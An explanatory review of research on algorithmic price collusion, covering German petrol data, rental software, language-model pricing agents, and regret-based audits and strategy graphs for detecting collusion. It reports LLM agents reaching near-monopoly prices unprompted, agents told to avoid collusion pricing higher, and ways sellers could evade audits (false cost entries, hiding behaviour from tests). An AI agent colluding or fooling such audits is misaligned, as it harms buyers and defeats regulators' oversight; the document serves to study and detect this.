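Pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the country's public price feed to measure the software's effect, but had to infer from the prices which stations used it.

In a draft from January 2021, they examined the number of price changes a day, the average size of a change, and how quickly a station responded to a rival's price change. For each measure at each station, they tested how strongly behaviour differed before and after every week, and took the week with the strongest difference as the candidate for a break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its three candidate weeks fell within four weeks of each other. For example, a station would count if its candidate weeks included week 75, when it went from four price changes a day to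 nine, and week 77, when it went from responding within 50 minutes to responding within 15.

About 30 percent of stations met this standard, most of them in mid-2017. The final version replaced the size of price changes with two other measures, the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. With this change, about 20 percent of stations counted as adopters, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

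Stations that adopt software may also have better managers or busier locations, either of which could raise margins without the software. The researchers therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands. A brand's headquarters can pay for software or train staff, so a station is more likely to adopt if many others of the same brand have done so, whatever its own manager is like.

| Stations compared | Change in margin, 2021 draft | Change in margin, final version |
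|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +9 percent (0.8 cents a litre) | about +15 percent |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No significant change | Much smaller than for other adopters |
| Small markets where only some stations adopted | No change (two stations) | No increase (two or three stations) |
| Small markets where every station adopted | +38 percent (3.2 cents a litre, two stations) | almost +40 percent (two or three stations) |

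The contrast with monopoly stations is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software only predicted demand better, it should have helped stations without rivals too. It may have failed to help them because it mainly tracks rivals, but then a lone adopter in a two-station market should have gained something, and it did not. The size of the effect is less certain. The estimated increase in fully automated two-station markets was 28 percent in a 2020 draft and 38 percent a year later.

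Stations in those markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the software was learning not to undercut.

The laboratory results complicate that reading. A station that changes its price once an hour completes about 8,760 rounds a year, while Calvano's agents typically needed hundreds of thousands to learn collusive prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes this mismatch and shows that more advanced algorithms learn such prices much faster, though only in some runs. The German software may also learn faster, or its makers may have trained it on old data first. The delay could also have a cause unrelated to learning.

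One such cause is a wrong adoption date. Suppose software raises a station's margin by 3 cents as soon as the station adopts it, but the analyst dates the adoption six months too early and studies the year after that date. The estimated effect is only 1.5 cents, and the increase seems delayed by six months.

Some stations may also be wrongly identified as adopters, because the search for a break always picks some week, even at a station where nothing happened. If the three candidate weeks were scattered at random over 100 weeks, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other at about one station in five. An analyst therefore has to look at how strong the breaks are and whether they cluster. The German breaks cluster in mid-2017, which chance alone would not produce. But a brand that reorganised its pricing by hand that summer could have produced a similar cluster.

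### Evidence from rents

In rental housing, the analyst knows more about who used the software. A 2023 working paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared American apartment buildings whose managers had adopted pricing software with other buildings in the same markets. Adopters raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts, as expected of software that follows demand closely. But rents were also higher where more of the market used the software.

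A single building's rents would not have been enough to distinguish better forecasting from weaker competition. Both can raise rents during a boom, but a manager who only forecasts better should also lower rents when demand falls. Rental software may also learn from different data than Calvano's agents did, since the RealPage case concerned competing landlords' confidential data as well as public prices.

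### Language models need far fewer rounds

Language models reach high prices much faster than Q-learning agents, because they start with general knowledge about business. As Garra describes the experiment, Fish and colleagues first tested several models as monopolists, reasoning that they would learn little about competition from a model that couldn't price well alone. They chose GPT-4. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each received its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, sales and profits, and its own notes, but not the demand formula. The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times and measured prices over the last 50 rounds.

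Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Under the prompt that stressed profit, many pairs earned close to monopoly profits, and some charged more than a monopolist would.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether each agent responded to the other, using a regression of this form:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

Both γ and δ were positive. If γ were 0.5 and δ were 0.2, and the rival permanently cut its price by 10 cents, the agent would lower its own price by 2 cents in the next round, by another 1 cent in the round after that, and eventually by 4 cents in all. This pattern fits a mild punishment that fades once the rival raises its price again, but it also fits two sellers that use each other's prices as clues about demand.

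Garra's replication with DeepSeek-V3.1 shows why prices that move together are weak evidence of overcharging. The two sellers' average prices were close to each other in most runs, but many of those runs ended near the competitive level. Under the prompt that stressed profit, 76 percent of runs ended above that level, compared with 29 percent under the other prompt.

### Differences that weaken collusion

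Most of these experiments pair two identical agents, but real competitors may use different models, data and goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025), Keppo, Li and colleagues varied these one at a time in the same simulated market, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if all prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

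| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22 percent |
| One patient agent, one that values only immediate profit | 1.62 | 1.47 | +10 percent |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 1.47 | +7 percent |
| Language model and Q-learning agent with learning switched off | 1.51* | 1.47 | +2 percent |
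| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58* | 1.47 | +8 percent |
| Larger and smaller version of the model | 1.78 | 1.47 | +21 percent |
| Three identical patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46 percent |
| Four identical patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23 percent |
| Five identical patient agents | 1.51* | 1.31 | +15 percent |

*Prices did not settle, so this is the average of the lowest price in the final round.

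The last three rows differ from the published figures because Keppo and colleagues compare every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and so report increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and five sellers still charged about 15 percent more than the competitive price for five. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is exactly what a single owner of all three products would charge. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but less than the published figures suggest.

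When the agents had different data, the better-informed one undercut the other. In a representative run, it learned to charge 1.55, while the agent without access to its rival's prices stayed at about 1.60. Differences in model size had almost no effect on the final price, but the agents took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for identical agents. The larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually followed.

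These results matter for drift because prices could rise by 10 percent or more with no change to the first seller's agent, if a rival buys a data feed it lacked or replaces its short-term profit target with a long-term one.

A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini suggests that differences between sellers don't reliably prevent high prices. Identical patient agents charged 57 percent more than the competitive price. Mixing patient and short-sighted agents reduced the gap to 36 percent, and giving agents unequal data reduced it to 42 percent. In both cases, prices were still above the monopoly price of 1.92.

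Prices that high are bad for the sellers too. At 2.31, the average for the identical pair, each would earn about 23.9 a round, barely more than the 22.3 it would earn under competition. The collusion index on profits would be only 0.14, although buyers would pay more than under a monopoly. This looks more like a pricing mistake than successful collusion, and an analyst who looked only at profits could miss it.

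### How far the laboratory resembles a real market

The simulated market leaves out much of what makes pricing difficult. Costs and demand stay constant, every seller offers one product, and no person overrides the agent. Calvano and colleagues relaxed some of these simplifications separately. With random demand, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80. When a competitor entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.60, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases.

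The number of available prices also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the index, measured on prices, fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano's team measured the index on profits and still found 0.70 with 100 prices. The difference between measuring on prices and on profits explains only part of this gap. Training time may explain the rest, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million rounds, while Calvano's team let its agents continue until their policies settled.

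Agents that learned to collude in one training run may not collude with agents from another. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different runs and switched off learning, the index on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop in the index on profits, from 0.85 to about 0.20, but they left learning on, and the new pairs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. A firm that trains its agent privately and then freezes it may therefore pose less risk than one whose agent keeps learning from live rivals.

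It is also unclear whether firms use these algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Language models are in commercial use, but the experiments ask a model to set one price from a short table of past results, and an airline's system probably does much more. The German study uses prices from a real market, but the researchers could not see the software. The laboratory experiments show that learning agents can produce high prices without being instructed to, and the German data show that margins rose where competing stations apparently automated their pricing. Neither shows that the German software learned the same behaviour as Calvano's agents.

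### What to look for in a price series

An analyst who has only prices and a cost estimate can look for several signs of such behaviour, though each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Feature | Innocent cause | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures of pricing behaviour change within a few weeks | New software that only follows costs more closely, or a new manager | Whether margins also rise |
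| Margins rise after rivals automate | Higher costs that the analyst cannot see, or stronger demand | Margins at similar sellers whose rivals have not automated |
| Margins rise only where every local rival has automated | Chains automated first in growing areas | Margins in those areas before the software arrived |
| A seller quickly matches price cuts but not increases | A price-matching promise to customers, or ordinary competition | Whether average margins rise or fall |
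| Prices drop sharply, then return over several rounds | A promotion or a clearance sale | Whether the drop follows a rival's price change |
| Rivals' prices move together | Shared wholesale costs | Whether they still do so after subtracting costs |

One such alternative is the price-matching policy that Shell introduced in Germany in 2015. A station matching its rivals' cuts under such a policy would respond as quickly as one whose software had learned to punish them.

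The price drop and gradual return is the best-known sign in the research, but it may never appear in market data. Researchers had to force a price cut to produce it, because once two agents have settled and stopped exploring, neither cuts its price and there is nothing to punish. In Calvano's experiment, 64 percent of sessions ended with each seller charging a constant price, and in most of the others the sellers alternated between two sets of prices. Two competing sellers with steady costs would also charge constant prices, at 1.47 instead of 1.78, and an analyst who doesn't know their costs and demand could not tell which price was the competitive one.

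## Can a seller's own records show that it is competing?

Two sellers that both charge a constant 1.47 look much like two that both charge 1.78, but changing its price would affect a seller's profit differently in each case. In the simulated market, where the unit cost is 1, a seller charging 1.78 against a rival at 1.78 could earn about 10 percent more in that round by charging 1.61. If both charge 1.47, a seller would earn less at any other price.

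*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit to test whether a seller is competing. The auditor takes the seller's record of its prices, its sales and the probabilities with which it chose each price, and estimates how much more it could have earned at other prices. This amount is the seller's calibrated regret. The auditor doesn't need the source code, the rivals' records or a model of demand, and needs only a plausible range for the seller's cost. The seller passes if its calibrated regret is low for at least one cost in that range.

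### Calibrated regret

Calibrated regret is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price:

calibrated regret = sum over all prices used of: share of rounds at that price × (average profit the best replacement would have earned in those rounds − average profit earned)

This calculation uses rivals' prices as they actually were. Computer scientists also call the measure swap regret. A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period.

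Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why the simpler measure is too weak. One buyer arrives in each round. The buyer's valuations of the two sellers' products are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer picks the product whose valuation exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither valuation exceeds the product's price. The first seller's cost is 0.1 and the second's is 0.2. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, and collusion to about 0.60 and 0.66.

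Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. The profits below are averages over all rounds.

| Buyers | Price charged | Profit | Best price for these buyers | Profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low valuations (25 percent) | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| All others (75 percent) | 0.66 | 0.158 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
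| Total | | 0.178 | | 0.197 |

The best single price for all buyers would be 0.52, which would earn 0.177 because no low-valuation buyer would pay it. The seller earned slightly more, so it has no external regret, even though it charges most buyers a collusive price. Its calibrated regret is 0.019, because that measure separately compares the 0.66 price with its best replacement.

External regret can also fail as a test of competition when no seller has private information. Many common learning algorithms choose prices based on each price's average result over the whole history. A rival can make some price look profitable in that history and then change its own behaviour, while the algorithm still uses the old results. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which a seller manipulates such an algorithm this way. Both sellers charge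 more than the competitive price in a fixed share of rounds and earn more than they could under competition, yet the external regret of both shrinks towards zero.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, reached a similar result for logit demand. If buyers cannot refuse to buy, two sellers that minimise only external regret can reach arbitrarily high prices, but sellers whose calibrated regret vanishes almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price, whether or not buyers can refuse. This result is the best theoretical support for the audit, though it requires both sellers to have low regret at their true costs.

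### Estimating sales at other prices

A record shows how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at another price. If the agent sometimes picks other prices at random, the auditor can estimate this from the logged probabilities:

estimated demand at a price = observed demand ÷ probability of that price, in rounds when the seller charged it, and 0 in all other rounds

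The auditor then averages these values over all rounds. Dividing by the probability corrects for an agent that tries a price more often in some conditions than in others. For example, 60 percent of buyers might pay 0.50 at busy times and 20 percent at quiet times, while the agent mostly tries that price at busy times.

| Period | Rounds | Probability of charging 0.50 | Rounds at 0.50 | Sales | Sales ÷ probability |
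|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 500 | 10 percent | 50 | 30 | 300 |
| Quiet | 500 | 2 percent | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 60 | 32 | 400 |

The correct estimate is the weighted one, 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40 percent. A simple average overstates it at 32 ÷ 60, or 53 percent.

The auditor uses these estimates to calculate the seller's regret at every cost in the plausible range and keeps the lowest result. The auditor then adds a margin for sampling error and passes the seller if the total is at most twice the target regret.

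Few firms log action probabilities. In 2025 Hartline and colleagues showed that an auditor can approximate them by counting how often each price appears within a time window, if the agent's policy changes slowly. They left open how to check this condition from the data. A sudden update would violate it, so the approximation is least reliable when an agent drifts.

### A high price that fits a higher cost

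The audit's main weakness is that a high price can look competitive if the auditor overestimates the seller's cost. In the same market without the private information, prices come in steps of 0.05. Suppose the seller charges 0.60 and its rival charges 0.65. The seller's share of buyers at any price p up to 0.65 is then 0.93875 − p.

| Assumed cost | Profit at 0.60 | Best price | Profit at best price | Regret |
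|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true cost) | 0.1694 | 0.50 | 0.1755 | 0.0061 |
| 0.15 | 0.1524 | 0.55 | 0.1555 | 0.0031 |
| 0.20 | 0.1355 | 0.55 | 0.1361 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 0.1186 | 0.60 | 0.1186 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.1016 | 0.60 | 0.1016 | 0 |

At its true cost, the seller gives up 0.0061 a round, or 3.6 percent of its profit, by charging 0.60 instead of 0.50. At any assumed cost between about 0.21 and 0.31, 0.60 is the best available price, so this loss, called regret, is zero. An auditor who accepts a cost of 0.30 as plausible would therefore find no fault with the seller, even though it charges 20 percent more than it would under competition.

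Learning agents can end up in this position by themselves. Hartline, Wang and Zhang gave two Q-learning agents their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and let them set prices for a million rounds, then repeated the experiment 100 times. The agents had no memory of earlier prices, so they could not punish each other, but most runs still ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With an example threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the cost would flag the seller, but one who allowed costs up to 0.3 would not.

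The estimate of 0.012 is about twice the regret in the table, and sampling error could account for much of the gap. Each agent explored in 1 percent of rounds and had 19 prices to choose from, so it tried each alternative about 526 times in a million rounds. Chance variation in that number typically shifts the estimated profit at 0.50 by about 0.008, more than the regret the auditor wants to measure. Picking the best of many noisy alternatives also tends to exaggerate the gain.

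An auditor needs to know the seller's cost more precisely to catch a smaller overcharge. In the logit market, where the true cost is 1 and the competitive price is 1.47, a high price would look competitive to an auditor who assumed the following costs.

| Price both charge | Increase over competitive price | Cost at which this price would be competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 9 percent | 1.14 |
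| 1.70 | 15 percent | 1.26 |
| 1.80 | 22 percent | 1.38 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 31 percent | 1.53 |

To catch a 9 percent overcharge, the auditor has to rule out a cost 14 percent above the true one. This may be possible for petrol, where wholesale prices are public, but harder for a hotel room, whose cost depends on how the owner allocates overheads. The audit also assumes that the cost stays the same in every round, so the auditor would need to adjust a petrol station's record for daily changes in wholesale prices.

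Hartline and colleagues propose two ways to narrow the range. Suppliers of pricing software could log the cost that each seller enters, and regulators could investigate what costs are reasonable in the market. A logged cost is useful only if it is true, so the auditor would have to compare it with invoices or accounts. Otherwise a seller could enter a false cost, such as 0.3, and its agent would optimise for that cost.

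*A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) instead compares how well two explanations fit the prices of several firms. If firms collude, each should take its partners' products into account in the same way as its own. The method still assumes constant marginal costs, and it can fail if the suspected partners' products are more distant substitutes than the firm's own. It also requires data on more than one seller, whereas any seller can take the calibrated-regret audit alone.

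### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit requires an agent to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. Many competitive sellers would fail this condition for harmless reasons, such as charging 2.99 but never 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang dropped the requirement by assuming the highest possible demand at untried prices. Demand cannot rise when a price rises, so a seller would sell at most as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it tried. The auditor uses that upper limit as the estimate. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would buy.

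Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 charges 0.50, its best price against a rival at 0.65, and earns 0.1755. The table shows what happens if the seller skips one other price and tries all the rest.

| Skipped price | Assumed demand | Assumed profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.789 (demand at 0.15) | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 0.55 | 0.439 (demand at 0.50) | 0.197 | 0.175 |
| 0.90 | 0.109 (demand at 0.85) | 0.087 | 0.056 |

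Skipping a price of 0.20 or 0.90 does no harm, because even the assumed profit is far below 0.1755. Skipping 0.55 creates an apparent regret of about 0.022, more than three times the regret of the seller that overcharged at 0.60. Under the new method, a seller therefore need not try prices that are clearly unprofitable or very close to one it did try, but it still has to experiment near its usual price.

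An agent that always charges the same price would fail the audit even if that price were competitive, because the auditor would assume it could sell just as much at the highest price on the list. Hartline and colleagues proved that no audit based on the same data can be more lenient without passing some sellers whose regret is high. Many agents stop exploring once they have settled on a price, and the audit cannot show whether these agents are competing unless their operators make them experiment.

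### How many rounds the audit needs

The 2024 paper gives a number of rounds after which the audit should be reliable:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × P ÷ r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, P the highest price, α the accepted probability of error, r the target regret and m the minimum probability of each price. For 5 prices, a highest price of 1, a 5 percent error, a target regret of 0.05 and a minimum probability of 0.01, the result is

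2 × 6.91 × 10,000 × 10,201 ≈ 1.4 billion rounds

An agent that quotes a new price to each of a million visitors a day would need almost four years, and one that changes its price once an hour about 160,000 years.

This number of rounds is sufficient but not necessary. The proof allows for the largest possible error, which grows with 1/m, in every round and divides the permitted error among all the prices. Typical errors are much smaller. In the example market, about 70,000 rounds would be enough to estimate, with a standard error of 0.01, the profit from a price that the agent tries 1 percent of the time. The 2025 paper left a tighter bound as an open problem. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, still gives a bound that grows in much the same way.

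More experimentation would shorten the audit, but it costs the seller money. Hartline, Long and Zhang suggest adding it by having an existing agent pick a price at random in a fraction k × m of the rounds. If the highest price is 1, this adds at most k × m to the seller's regret.

| Minimum probability of each price | Random rounds | Sufficient number of rounds | Maximum added regret |
|---|---|---|---|
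| 0.002 | 1 percent | 35 billion | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 5 percent | 1.4 billion | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 25 percent | 61 million | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the exploration alone could cause regret equal to the full target of 0.05. The actual loss is usually smaller. In the example market, with five evenly spaced prices from 0.1 to 0.9, it would be about 0.004 a round.

The audit can still give the wrong result. With a target regret of 0.05, the seller that charged 0.60 would pass, because its regret was only 0.0061. The target has to be about 0.003 to fail that seller reliably, since the audit guarantees failure only when a seller's regret is at least twice the target. The sufficient number of rounds then rises to roughly 390 billion, and even a perfectly competitive seller would exceed the target because it loses 0.004 to exploration.

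The simulation with Q-learning agents compared the estimated regret directly with a threshold, leaving out the official margin for sampling error. After those million rounds, that margin would have been about 150, in a market where no seller can earn more than 1 a round. Every seller, competitive or not, would have failed the audit as written. A usable version therefore needs a smaller margin that still controls the error rate. Hartline and colleagues recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent transactions.

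### Does failing the audit mean colluding?

Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that a seller may fail the test without colluding, because any poor choice of price creates regret. In the example, charging 0.40 instead of 0.50 produces a regret of 0.014, more than twice that of the seller at 0.60, although buyers pay less. An auditor concerned with overcharging could count only the gains from switching to lower prices.

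Sellers that overcharge by mistake are harder to judge because, as Hartline's review points out, nobody can distinguish an ignorant seller that posts a high price from a shrewd one that posts it hoping others will follow. The review therefore defines competitive behaviour as vanishing calibrated regret and leaves collusion undefined. Hartline and colleagues argue that this standard is fair to sellers, because algorithms that meet it are readily available and a firm has no good business reason to use one that doesn't optimise.

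With this definition, an auditor can establish an overcharge without knowing what caused it. Researchers still disagree about whether Calvano's agents learned to punish undercutting or merely stopped exploring too soon, but agents that charge 1.78 have high regret in either case.

The harder objection is that calibrated regret takes rivals' prices as given, although a seller that undercuts may start a price war. In the experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, forced price cuts usually lost money, and an audit that counts only the first round's gain faults an agent for avoiding such a loss. Nisan and Zerah explain that Q-learning agents take future profit into account, which is why they can keep prices high when other learners cannot.

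Hartline, Long and Zhang regard high prices that depend on such reactions as collusive, so they think the audit should catch the conduct that the objection describes. They also quote Judge Breyer, who asked in a 1988 ruling how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The audit is a way to check compliance with such an order, but whether to issue one is a policy question.

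*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can be high without threats or mistakes. In its model, one seller uses a learning algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, while the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts. Prices can end up near the monopoly level, and neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm. The second seller gives up profit in individual rounds, but its high prices lead the first to charge more too, which raises the second seller's overall profit.

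Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the second seller would fail the audit. They are right, but the first seller would pass. In the logit market, a seller whose rival always charges 1.92 makes the most profit by charging 1.66, so it would have no regret and pass the audit while charging 13 percent more than the competitive price. A regulator that audits only one seller could clear it while buyers continue to overpay, so all the main sellers in a market have to take the audit.

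Even then, some coordination may go undetected. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that bidding agents can coordinate without raising any one bidder's regret above that of an honest but noisy bidder, though part of their argument is a conjecture.

A newer argument for the audit is that the main alternative may be unworkable. That alternative, found in several recent laws and proposals, is to require competing algorithms to act independently, without exchanging information even implicitly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that, for a broad class of algorithms, there are games in which sellers with vanishing calibrated regret inevitably generate useful information about each other through their actions. A ban on all such information would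 also rule out these competitive learners.

The proof shows that such games exist, but not that ordinary markets are among them. In the logit market studied by Nisan and Zerah, learners with vanishing calibrated regret settle near the competitive price, and there one seller's choices reveal almost nothing useful about the other's. The result is a good reason not to ban every correlation between prices, but it doesn't show how often a narrower rule, such as a ban on sharing confidential data, would hinder competition.

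### From a fixed period to continuing detection

A pass applies only to the period audited. Hartline, Wang and Zhang give the example of a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, and its records contain no trace of the collusive one. More generally, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that a series of prices shows how a policy responded to the situations that arose, not how it would have responded to others.

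Hartline, Long and Zhang left open how to run the audit continuously, without fixing its length in advance. Extending the audit period would hide late changes. If an agent competes for nine months and then charges 0.60 for three months, its average regret over the year is only about 0.0015. Shorter audits would dilute the change less, but each would have less data, and repeating them would produce more false alarms.

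Statisticians have developed most of the necessary tools for other purposes. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) uses logged action probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Its error limits hold however often the analyst checks the results, even if the policy that produced the data changes. An auditor could use this method to track the estimated gain from replacing 0.60 with 0.50.

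To turn that estimate into an alarm, the auditor could keep a running score, as in the fair-bet test described earlier, and multiply it in each round by

1 + b × (estimated gain from the replacement − allowed regret)

where b is a small positive number. If the true gain stays within the allowance, the multiplier averages no more than 1. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes scores that, like the cumulative-sum chart, don't make a late change outweigh months of good behaviour. With such a score, an alarm threshold of 10 million guarantees an average of at least 10 million rounds before a false alarm.

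The detection delay would still be long. Suppose an agent drifts to 0.60 in the example market and tries 0.50 in 2 percent of rounds. With a well-chosen b and almost no allowance, a rough calculation gives a delay of about three million rounds. That is about a month for a website that quotes a new price to each of 100,000 visitors a day, but over 300 years for an agent that sets one price an hour. A good demand forecast can shorten the delay, because the auditor then needs the random trials only to correct the forecast's errors.

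Looking for a change in price also helps when the auditor doesn't know the seller's exact cost. Against a rival at 0.65, a price of 0.50 is the best choice for costs between about 0.01 and 0.11, and 0.60 is the best choice for costs between about 0.21 and 0.31. If an agent moves from 0.50 to 0.60 while its rival stays at 0.65, no single cost makes both prices the best choice. Its cost would need to have risen by at least 0.10, and the auditor can check supplier invoices or wholesale prices for such an increase without knowing the exact cost in either period. This works only if the agent once charged a competitive price. If it has charged 0.60 since its first day, there is no change to detect, and the auditor still has to estimate its cost.

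## What does access to the agent itself add?

If two pricing agents have both charged 1.78 for a year and no longer experiment, their records cannot show how either would respond to a price cut, but an auditor with access to the agents could find out.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and weights | The program and the numbers it learned in training | Read the pricing rule, if it is in a readable form |
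| Frozen copy | A working agent with learning switched off | Find the price it would set in a chosen situation |
| Reasoning traces | The text a language model writes while working towards a decision | See which considerations the agent wrote down |

### Reading the pricing rule

In collusion cases, courts look for communication between firms partly because they cannot see the strategy in a manager's head. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that software's strategy is "in principle, observable". Harrington proposes banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, which an authority could check for by examining the code or by entering data and observing the resulting prices.

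Banning a property of pricing algorithms works best if the property is common in collusive algorithms and rare in competitive ones. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of collusive agents and 10 percent of competitive ones, and 50 of 1,000 agents collude. The test would flag 40 collusive agents and 95 competitive ones. Harrington suggests using simulations to find better properties to ban. Researchers would let learning agents compete, look for features that appear only when prices end up high, and rerun the market with those features banned to see whether prices fall.

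A pricing rule that undercuts the cheapest rival by a fixed amount is easy to read. The program of a Q-learning agent reveals little about its prices, but its table of learned values contains the whole rule, which an auditor can read by finding the highest entry in each row. A neural network has no such table, and Hartline and colleagues object that its code gives little information about its behaviour, that inspection takes costly expert work, and that it can leak trade secrets. Giving the auditor the weights does not solve the problem, because the pricing rule is spread across all of them.

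Hartline and colleagues also describe how a regulator could instead publish a formal specification of competitive behaviour and require each seller to submit a machine-checkable proof that its algorithm meets it. The regulator would not have to interpret the code, but it would have to write a specification that separates competition from collusion. A proof about the agent's current table of values would also not cover any changes the agent learns later.

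A language model's instructions are easy to read, but they can be misleading. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in the usual two-seller market with a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Agents told to maximise profit charged an average of 1.67. Agents also told to avoid collusion charged an average of 1.90, and earned less because they often charged more than even a monopolist would. An auditor who saw only the instructions would have considered the agents told to avoid collusion safer for buyers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed similar instructions better.

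Comparing two versions of the files shows whether they changed, but not whether the change affects prices. An agent can also drift while its weights stay the same, as the Claude Code complaints showed.

### Asking a frozen copy

An auditor who cannot read the rule can still query it. For example, the auditor enters a cost of 1.00 and a rival's price of 1.47, notes the agent's price, and then changes only the rival's price.

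An agent with ten inputs that can each take ten values has 10 billion possible situations, too many to test one by one. Harrington argues that an auditor studying how an agent responds to rivals may need to vary only the rivals' prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. With 15 rival prices and 100 sampled conditions, that takes 1,500 queries.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that such tests are enough, because the inputs in real use may differ greatly from those the regulator thought of. A firm could also hide collusive behaviour from the test. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An auditor can reduce both problems by taking inputs from the agent's own log and altering only the rival's price, so that the queries look like ordinary business.

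### The strategy graph

Eschenbaum and Meylahn show how an auditor can combine the answers of two frozen agents into a strategy graph, a map of the market. Each state is a pair of prices from the last round. For each state, the auditor asks both agents what they would charge next and draws an arrow to the resulting pair of prices. Every state has exactly one outgoing arrow, so the arrows eventually lead to a state, or a cycle of states, that the market never leaves.

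In the smallest example, each seller can charge 1.47 (the competitive price), 1.92 (the monopoly price) or 1.70 (halfway between), so there are nine states. The table shows where the arrows lead under a competitive pair of rules and under a collusive pair.

| Prices in the last round | Next prices under competition | Next prices under collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.47 | Both 1.47 | Both 1.92 |
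| Both 1.92 | Both 1.47 | Both 1.92 |
| Any of the other seven pairs | Both 1.47 | Both 1.47 |

In the competitive graph, all the other states point directly to the end point, where both sellers charge 1.47. In the collusive graph, seven states point to a round in which both charge 1.47, and a single arrow leads from that round to the end point at 1.92.

The round at 1.47 is the punishment for a price cut. A seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.70 earns about 41 instead of 33.7 in the round when it cuts, but only 22.3 in the next, before both sellers return to 1.92. It gains about 7 and then loses about 11, so the cut pays only if the seller values the next round's profit at less than about 63 percent of the current round's.

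Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure the funnel by finding the state, other than the end point itself, that lies on the most return paths to the end point. They count those paths, including the one that starts at that state. The count is 1 in the competitive graph and 8 in the collusive one. They also count the states that lead directly to the end point and calculate the average number of steps needed to reach it.

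To test the measures, the researchers trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents for a million rounds each, with 15 possible prices and therefore 225 states. They varied how much the agents valued future profit, so that some pairs learned to compete and others learned to charge high prices.

| Measure | Competitive example | Collusive example | Correlation with the collusion index in 1,800 learned pairs |
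|---|---|---|---|
| Return paths through the busiest state | 1 | 8 | +0.67 |
| States leading directly to the end point, including itself | 9 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Average steps to the end point | 0.9 | 1.7 | +0.57 |

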